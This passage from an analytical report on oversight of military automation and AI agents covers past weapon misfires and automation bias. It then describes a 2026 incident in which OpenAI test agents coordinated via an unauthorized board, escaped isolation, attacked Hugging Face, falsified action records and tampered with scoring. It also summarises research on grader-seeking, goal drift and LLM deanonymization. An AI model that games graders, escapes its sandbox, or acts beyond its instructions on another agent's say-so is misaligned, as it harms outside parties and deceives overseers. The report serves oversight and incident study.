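The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Defense Secretary, compared the shootdowns with the volume of friendly air traffic. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 units deployed, they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate per observation could lead to deaths. By Hawley's count, however, two of the 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. A commander would have trusted the system based on its error rate per observation but switched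 off automatic mode based on its error rate per engagement.

People had noticed the weaknesses well before the war. The identification equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had the resolve to fix it. There were anecdotal reports of near misses in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on that mode, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

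### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing throughout, but several sailors believed it was descending towards them, and one of them reported this to the captain shortly before he fired.

The mistake began with an identification signal. A crewman selected the aircraft on the display as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that read identification signals stayed pointed at the airfield instead of following the aircraft. It apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the crewman announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor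 checked the airline timetable in a dark room and found no matching flight. The airliner was late, and the timetable involved a change of time zone.

One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft. The crew warned the aircraft several times by radio and got no reply.

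The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes. Several sailors remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the aircraft was at 13,500 feet when the missile hit. The wreck fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds later. The investigators suggested that after the aircraft was reported as an F-14, one of the crew unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They recommended no punishment. They wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

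Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed that the errors had decided the outcome. An unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and ignoring its warnings, and the false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Crowe did recommend changing the display, which showed altitude as a number but not whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

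Without the tapes, investigators might have accepted the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on all these points. Anyone investigating a strange report about an AI system should therefore secure the logs before relying on anyone's memory, even an honest witness's.

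### The South African gun, 2007

On 12 October 2007 the South African army was firing eight twin-barrelled anti-aircraft guns at ground targets at its Lohatla training centre. The gun at the right-hand end of the line jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it fired again, it swung left along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

Accounts of the burst differ, but in all of them it was too short for anyone to intervene. The defence minister told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. A gun of this type fires roughly nine rounds a second from each barrel, so 15 to 20 rounds would have taken about two seconds.

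In the accident, the gun was set to manual, and both the military board of inquiry and the police ruled out a software fault, though the accident often appears in lists of killings by robots. The board found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, according to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*. If those pins had sheared before the exercise, a randomly chosen line of eight guns would have had an 87% chance of including at least one gun with a sheared pin.

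The minister said the manufacturer had never told South Africa that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Richard Young, an outside defence contractor, disputed the finding that nobody had been negligent. From the information available, he thought the crew had not fitted the mechanical stops that limit how far a gun can turn. Outsiders could not easily settle the question. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the minister had promised to publish the results, but a later minister told parliament that, because the matter was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would brief her personally if she asked.

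### The Soviet missile alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and radar did not confirm the launches. He reported the warning as a false alarm, though he was not certain, and relaxed only when the missiles failed to arrive some 23 minutes later.

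Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite looked at the American missile fields from a low angle so that the atmosphere would filter out background light. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana were almost exactly in line. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the sensor, where it would have looked like rocket exhaust. This is an inference, but the following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, which fits this explanation.

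Many accounts overstate Petrov's role by saying he saved the world single-handedly. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that alerts went up the chain of command automatically, that Petrov could neither order nor prevent a launch, and that false alarms were fairly common. The leadership would also have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Petrov later said that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the system had entered service too early.

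Petrov could doubt the computer because he had a simple expectation independent of it. Operators have more difficulty forming such an expectation about a modern AI system. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be sure its assessment is correct.

### The US Navy's drone boats, 2025

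The most recent of these cases come from tests before fielding. On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a Californian harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy paused the activity and added safety procedures. The Navy blamed "an inadvertent command" but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

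Weeks later, one drone boat stalled during a Navy demonstration. While officials were trying to fix the software, another drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

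Reuters verified a video of the collision, so what the boats did is well established, but the explanation rests on one anonymous source. The Navy declined to comment. In July 2026 it used the same type of boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, in a live-fire exercise for the first time (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

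A civilian accident shows what an open inquiry can add. An unmanned research vessel belonging to a US government agency collided with a pleasure boat on Lake Erie. The independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vessel was hard to detect and that nobody had monitored it properly, and it called for new rules for such vessels (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

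### Incidents that may not have happened as reported

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for a US Air Force wing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator when the operator kept forbidding strikes. News outlets around the world reported this as a test result. Hamilton then told the organisers, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run such a simulation. It is not evidence that any military system has behaved this way, though it may illustrate a real danger.

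In its 2021 report, the United Nations panel of experts on Libya did not establish that the Kargu-2, a small armed drone made in Turkey, had picked its own target in any particular attack, or that it had killed anyone while doing so. The drone still has a reputation, based on that report, as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating convoys in 2020, and described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But "remotely engaged" could equally describe an operator steering the drone.

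Claims about current wars need the same care. The Pentagon has confirmed that its forces relied on the AI system Maven in the campaign against Iran, but that does not show whether AI contributed to any particular mistaken strike. To establish that, an investigator would have to know which system proposed the target, what data it used, and what the approving officer saw and changed. In Ukraine, an attack by an unmanned boat is by itself weak evidence of autonomy, since Reuters found that Ukraine's sea drones were mainly remote-controlled.

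### Why operators miss things

In several of these cases, information that could have prevented the harm existed, but the people who needed it did not have it or did not use it.

| Case | Time to act | Where the missing information was |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | In the wider air picture, which the battery could not receive |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Three minutes 40 seconds | On the ship's own displays |
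| South African gun, 2007 | About two seconds | With the manufacturer, according to the minister |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Under half an hour | On ground radars, which showed no missiles |

The Patriot crew and the Vincennes crew made opposite mistakes. The Patriot crew showed automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer reports even when other evidence contradicts it or is missing. The Vincennes crew trusted one another over the computer. Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crew but could have made things worse for the Vincennes crew. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines both cases and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

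Experiments since the 1990s have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the information directly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that was plainly visible on the gauges, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without it.

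A reliable system can make this worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored simulated engines for faults. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system varied between more and less reliable periods caught about 80%. Hawley writes that long periods of success also made Patriot crews complacent.

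The largest study with a military task is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Their choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be.

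This result suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers more likely to over-trust an AI system than no course would. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, who faced no enemy and no consequences. Trained crews may behave differently, though the Patriot crews were fully trained and their training had taught them to trust the computer too much.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a harsher situation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory which of the two a further image showed and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, though they had no reason to believe it saw better than they did. Their accuracy fell from about 70%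 to about 50%, no better than guessing. These figures probably overstate the effect on an analyst who has time to look again, because the task was deliberately hard and the images appeared only briefly.

Operators who have nothing to do but watch also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them. The general in charge of Army air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the operator has to work out what the system has been doing, whether it is right and how to stop it. Simulator practice helps with known emergencies but, as Hawley points out, it is hard to train people for extreme situations, which are the ones that require them to intervene.

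Supervising many systems at once leaves less time for each. Researchers estimate how many robots one person can supervise by dividing the time a robot can safely go unwatched by the time it takes to check it, then adding one. If a drone can be left alone for nine minutes and a check takes one minute, an operator can supervise ten. But if one drone does something odd and the operator spends five minutes on it, the others go unwatched for up to 13 minutes, four more than is safe. An operator working at the limit therefore has a strong reason to ignore odd behaviour that seems harmless, and an unexpected capability would usually seem harmless at first.

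Approval can also become routine. Suppose an officer reviews 200 target recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and 1% of them are wrong. The officer has less than two and a half minutes for each and will see about a hundred correct recommendations for every wrong one. Nobody can tell from the approval records whether the officer is still checking. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that "positive human control" often means little more than a person sitting at the console.

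Airport screening software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener spots it. A headquarters could measure its officers' attention in the same way, by inserting four false recommendations into each day's list and blocking anyone from acting on them. If the officers caught 90 of 120 in a month, commanders would know that officers were missing about a quarter of such errors. The false recommendations would have to vary, or officers would learn to recognise the planted ones and miss the system's real errors.

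The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches Patriot crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considered this an improvement, but he thought that the training was still too short and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot software in 2017, especially when events departed from the script.

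### How a report travels upward

Suppose the operator of a reconnaissance drone notices that it has started following a car nobody told it to follow. The operator can tell a supervisor, who can tell the unit's safety officer or the office that bought the drone. That office can ask the manufacturer. At each step, someone has to decide that this is worth passing on, and the forms were designed for other kinds of events.

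The US armed forces sort mishaps by the damage they cause. Class A, the most serious, covers deaths, permanent total disability and the most expensive losses. The Navy's count of Class A mishaps involving aircraft and ships reached a ten-year high in 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). This system reliably draws attention to serious accidents. The drone following a car has caused no damage, so its behaviour does not count as a mishap. It has also met all its requirements, so a form for defective equipment does not fit well either. The repository proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill would give the operator somewhere to report it.

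Near-miss reporting works best in civil aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days. NASA can collect these reports fairly because it has no power to punish anyone. Petrov's account of being investigated, and the reprimand recommended for the Patriot officer, suggest why soldiers might prefer not to report near misses.

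American military safety investigators do offer something similar. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the results to punish them. A separate legal investigation decides who was responsible. These protections encourage people to be candid, but they also usually keep the frankest testimony inside the military.

Civil aviation is also better at spreading warnings from one user to all the others. American rules require aircraft manufacturers to report certain dangerous defects to the regulator, which can order every owner in the country to inspect their aircraft. If the maker of the South African gun had had a similar duty, the army might have found the ten sheared pins before the exercise. A similar rule for military AI would require a vendor to tell every military customer when any of them discovered a new ability. Secrecy would make this difficult, because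 a customer may not want even its allies to know what its systems can do, and an enemy could exploit a list of weaknesses.

Public databases fill part of the gap, but they rely mostly on news reports. The AI Incident Database's *U.S. Navy Unmanned Vessel Reportedly Capsized Support Boat After Receiving Inadvertent Command* covers the June 2025 accident. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) covers both drone-boat accidents in an AI-written summary and attributes them to AI malfunctions. That attribution is more definite than the evidence supports, because the Navy has not said whether a person or a machine sent the command in June.

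Incident titles can also be wrong. The AI Incident Database files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under a title that assigns the battery to the US Air Force, though it belonged to the Army. Its title for the F-18 case describes a system that misclassified an aircraft and an operator who approved the shot, but in Hawley's account the radar reported a nonexistent missile and the officer never meant to fire. Someone who counted causes from the titles alone would misunderstand how the safeguard failed.

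### Which cases reach the public

An accident is more likely to become public if it kills people from another country, happens where civilians can see it, or leaves wreckage. The Tornado's crew were British, Flight 655 was an airliner, and local rescuers were called to the June capsizing in a Californian harbour. A mistaken recommendation on a classified network has none of these features. Even for the public cases, much remains secret. The Defense Science Board released a summary of its Patriot report that runs to a few pages and kept the full report classified, and the public version of the Vincennes report leaves out names and many technical passages.

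Analysts cannot use the incident record to calculate how often military AI fails. Aviation authorities publish accidents per 100,000 flight hours, but a similar rate for AI systems would require knowing how many hours they had run and how many failures went unreported. The public cases are also a biased sample of causes, because an accident that investigators can explain with a broken pin or a missing code is easier to publish than one whose explanation would reveal how a current weapon works.

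The cases support a narrower conclusion about limited automation. Patriot and the Soviet satellites applied fixed rules in conditions their designers had not planned for, such as a sky full of friendly aircraft or sunlight at an unusual angle. The systems did not acquire new abilities or pursue aims of their own. The aircrews who found a new use for the GBU-12 bomb came closer to discovering an unexpected capability, and they had good reason to report it because it was useful.

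## Goals nobody assigned: how they came to light in AI agents

No armed force has publicly documented a fielded AI system pursuing an unassigned goal, which is an aim that nobody set but that the system's behaviour consistently serves. The evidence for such goals comes from general-purpose agents of the kind that defence organisations now buy. The largest case happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

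OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. In each task, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, other methods would not count. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep off the internet and isolated from one another.

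About 1,200 AI agents began exchanging messages through a server meant to supply software packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, in which agents took control of servers and copied private data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

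Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI let reason longer were more likely to join the board.

METR inferred the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. It had AI tools classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the software that scored the test, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30, it was to find solutions or records.

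The agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours. They kept going because a published paper about the test led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the flags immediately and received full marks. The attack could not improve their scores, and it makes sense only as a response to the check they expected.

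The aim of passing their own tasks does not explain some of the agents' behaviour. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own prospects were probably near zero already. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this training carried over to unofficial channels. The records therefore suggest two aims that nobody assigned: passing by any available means, and making the group of agents more capable.

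These conclusions about motive are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better than they were, and it had no time to check the motive classifications carefully. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which METR elsewhere lists among the questions a full investigation should answer, as The Decoder reports. The only account of how it arose comes from OpenAI.

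### Ten weeks of signs

OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' part in the attack ten weeks after the first known message between agents. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
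| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff, who traced it to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the package server | Security staff, who repaired it and unknowingly erased the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board, a day after testing resumed | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
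| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI's security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI's decisive alert, which came eight days after the first break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

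The alarms at OpenAI concerned network traffic, a crashed server and credentials. None tracked the agents' goals, although the agents often stated them in their reasoning. OpenAI had software that reads this reasoning for signs of misconduct but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident.

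One team saw the message board in May, and the on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security hole, closed it and restarted the test with the same model.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it reported having shut down all work using that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

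### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The incident suggests that the agents were seeking a high score from the grader, the software that scores a model's output, instead of trying to do what OpenAI intended. Ordinary tests cannot confirm this, because a model that seeks a high score behaves identically to one that tries to follow its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

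Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They repeated the experiment with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training.

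| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher under the first belief, by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Further training had made the model much more responsive to the grader.

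The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wanted and what another party wanted. In preliminary experiments that described only one party's wishes, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might also have been trying to please the user. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

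Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into models because a model can recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. In one example, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A military that rents a closed model usually cannot retrain copies of it, so it would have to ask the vendor to run the test. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but they don't establish how often finished products behave this way, because they come mainly from programming tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI never released.

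### Losing a goal over a long task

An agent can also start with the right goal and drift away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pressed the agents to pursue profit, but never ordered them to change their goal. The drift score is the share of money invested in line with the goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in the run with pressure. Shares of 80% and 60%, for instance, give a score of 0.2.

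When the goal was stated plainly, all four models drifted from it, by 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and by 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift, but was not enough in a harder test where the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. In that test, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although in the most difficult conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held.

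Agents generally failed more by not undoing earlier work than by taking new wrong actions. Suppose a supply agent is ordered to save fuel until a depot reopens and then to deliver as fast as possible. If it keeps saving fuel after the depot reopens, a monitor that checks only for forbidden actions will miss the failure. Staff need to check whether the agent has stopped following temporary instructions once they end.

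Arike and colleagues tested why the models drifted. Filling the gap with meaningless text of the same length caused much less drift, so the passage of time was not the main cause. Replacing the agent's own earlier responses with nonsense caused more drift as the examples accumulated, which suggests that agents copy whatever they have been doing. They call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also advise against using their test to compare newer models, which can work for far longer.

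*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of tests that scores motive separately from ability. The researchers gave each of 13 models one score for pursuing aims that conflict with human intent, one for harmful capability and one for evading monitors, then multiplied the three. The result had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, where a failure counted only if an agent achieved a harmful aim and a monitor missed it. With only 13 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95, and some correlation is expected because the researchers built the cases around the same traits they had scored. The more useful finding for a buyer is that Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite a similar capability score, a difference that a capability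 test alone would have missed.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

As with groups of agents, investigators ask whether an assumed goal predicts an agent's behaviour better than its instructions do. Suppose a logistics agent must plan the fastest safe deliveries, and convoys of more than ten trucks need an officer's approval. An investigator suspects the agent is avoiding approval.

Most of its plans will be uninformative, because the fastest plan often needs no approval anyway. If this is true of 180 plans out of 200, the evidence is in the other 20. Suppose the agent chose the plan without approval in 17 of them. An agent choosing at random would do so at least that often only about once in 800 attempts. Three further observations would strengthen the case:

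- The agent reaches the same end by different means. It splits one convoy in two, delays part of another until the next day and records a third as two separate missions.
- It persists when blocked. Staff forbid it to split convoys, and it starts delaying trucks more often.
- Its behaviour follows the reward. Staff raise the limit to 15 trucks, and convoys of 11 to 15 trucks start to appear.

An agent that avoids approval may still be obeying orders. If approval takes an hour, avoiding it lets the agent deliver faster. The staff can test this explanation by approving every request immediately. If the agent still avoids approval, speed does not explain its behaviour.

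The July incident meets the first criterion well. Agents tried to replace the programs under attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring. These efforts had little in common except that each might have produced a passing grade. The evidence of persistence is slightly weaker, because the agents that rebuilt the message board soon after OpenAI erased it were in new runs. The persistence therefore belonged to the model, not to any one agent. Nobody varied the reward during the incident, though researchers did in the o3 experiment, which used a different model.

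The agents often wrote about fooling the automated scorer but very rarely about hiding from people, which is evidence against a broader aim of escaping human control. They also did not try to alert anyone, and METR found only three to six agents that considered it.

### Explanations to rule out first

Odd behaviour often has a simpler explanation than an unassigned goal. The table compares the main ones with the evidence from July.

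| Explanation | How to check it | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread its instructions | State the limit more plainly and run the task again | Unlikely, because many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task |
| Somebody else gave the order | Trace the messages the agent received | Partly true: 25 of the 100 agents had taken an assignment or a share of the work from others |
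| The agent was playing a role | Remove cues that suggest a game or a test | Unsettled, because OpenAI had asked the agents to act as hackers |
| The agent copied its earlier steps | Replace those steps and continue the run | METR did not test this |
| It was chance | Repeat the task with new cases | Unlikely, because over 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined in |

Several of these checks require running the model again under changed conditions. METR could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident. The hundreds of agents are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so they were not independent cases. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

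Investigators are more likely to be misled by coincidence when they search old records for anything suspicious. If they check the logistics agent's 20 informative plans for 50 unrelated hidden aims, they have about a 6% chance of finding at least one aim that fits 17 or more of the plans by luck. They should therefore name the suspected aim first and test it on new plans.

Højmark and colleagues cite a deeper objection to attributing goals to models, Turner's 2022 argument that a model can keep taking actions that earn high reward without having any concept of reward. Training may only have left it with habits that earned reward in the past. Arike and colleagues avoid the problem by describing only behaviour and making no claim about what happens inside the model. That may be enough for a commander who needs to predict the system. The distinction matters more to whoever has to fix the system,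 because a habit may disappear when its trigger does, while a system that pursues a goal will look for another route.

Written reasoning helps to tell these apart, but it is incomplete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39% to 42%. At least some of those actions therefore came without any mention of the grader.

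### What carries over to military systems

The models are partly shared, since the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service offers versions of ChatGPT. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the model it runs on, and the software around it can limit their effects but not remove them. But the research model that drove the July attack was never for sale, so a military would not have been running it.

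OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If one run in a hundred had caused trouble before, a hundredfold drop would leave one in 10,000, or about one a day for an organisation whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks daily. Ordinary staff work should cause fewer problems than tasks that ask an agent to break into software. But a military cyber unit's work is closer to the July conditions, in which OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability and had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work. Such a unit would have its own reason to ask for a version without those filters.

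Narrower tools offer real protection because an agent that can only read stock levels and draft routes has few ways to pursue any other aim. A closed network protects less than it appears to. OpenAI had also cut its agents off from the internet, except through a shared server they needed for software, and in July the agents eventually gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Classified networks need shared servers too, and those networks contain systems worth attacking.

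Military work will also include impossible tasks. For example, a commander may ask an agent to find a missile launcher that left the area yesterday. OpenAI is now training its models to report such problems or stop. A military could test for this before fielding an agent by giving it tasks with no solution and recording what it does after it fails.

In the July evidence, one agent stopped because attacking Hugging Face went beyond its instructions, then carried on when another agent posted permission with a six-minute deadline. Neither agent had authority to approve the attack. An enemy able to post messages where military agents coordinate could give them a new goal in the same way.

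## Intelligence and cyber systems, where no misfire is visible

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crashed a server, misused credentials and broke into another company, and security staff could investigate each event. When an AI system that helps write intelligence reports makes an error, it may appear only as a judgement worded like all the others in the report, and the reader usually can't check it that day.

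Sometimes nobody can ever check whether an intelligence model's output was correct. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of a model that flags someone as a threat. If the person never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something else may have prevented the attack. Secrecy makes problems even harder to spot, because two analysts on different classified programmes may each see the same odd result, but neither has clearance to learn about the other's.

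Agencies are nevertheless giving AI more of this work. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes analysts using language models in classified settings to process raw intelligence and draft reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "co-workers" would help draft key judgements within a couple of years (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*). The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, argues that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. He promises to correct course along the way (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*), which the agency can do only if somebody notices the errors.

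### Four abilities an agency might not expect

A system that summarises reports might turn out to be able to identify people whose names the agency has removed. American agencies replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, and that agency records the request and its decision. According to Just Security, a model that reads several reports together could work out the name without any request.

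In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed that current models can identify people from anonymized text. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The agent needed no special training, and each search cost between $1 and $4. These people were easier to find than most because they had not tried to hide. In a harder test on partly redacted interviews, the agent identified nine of 33 scientists and apparently got two wrong, though the researchers could not fully confirm the matches.

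An agency could search an agent's output and search queries for names that appear in none of the documents the agent read and match no request on file. A program can do this, but it would miss an agent that worked out a name and used it only to decide what to read next.

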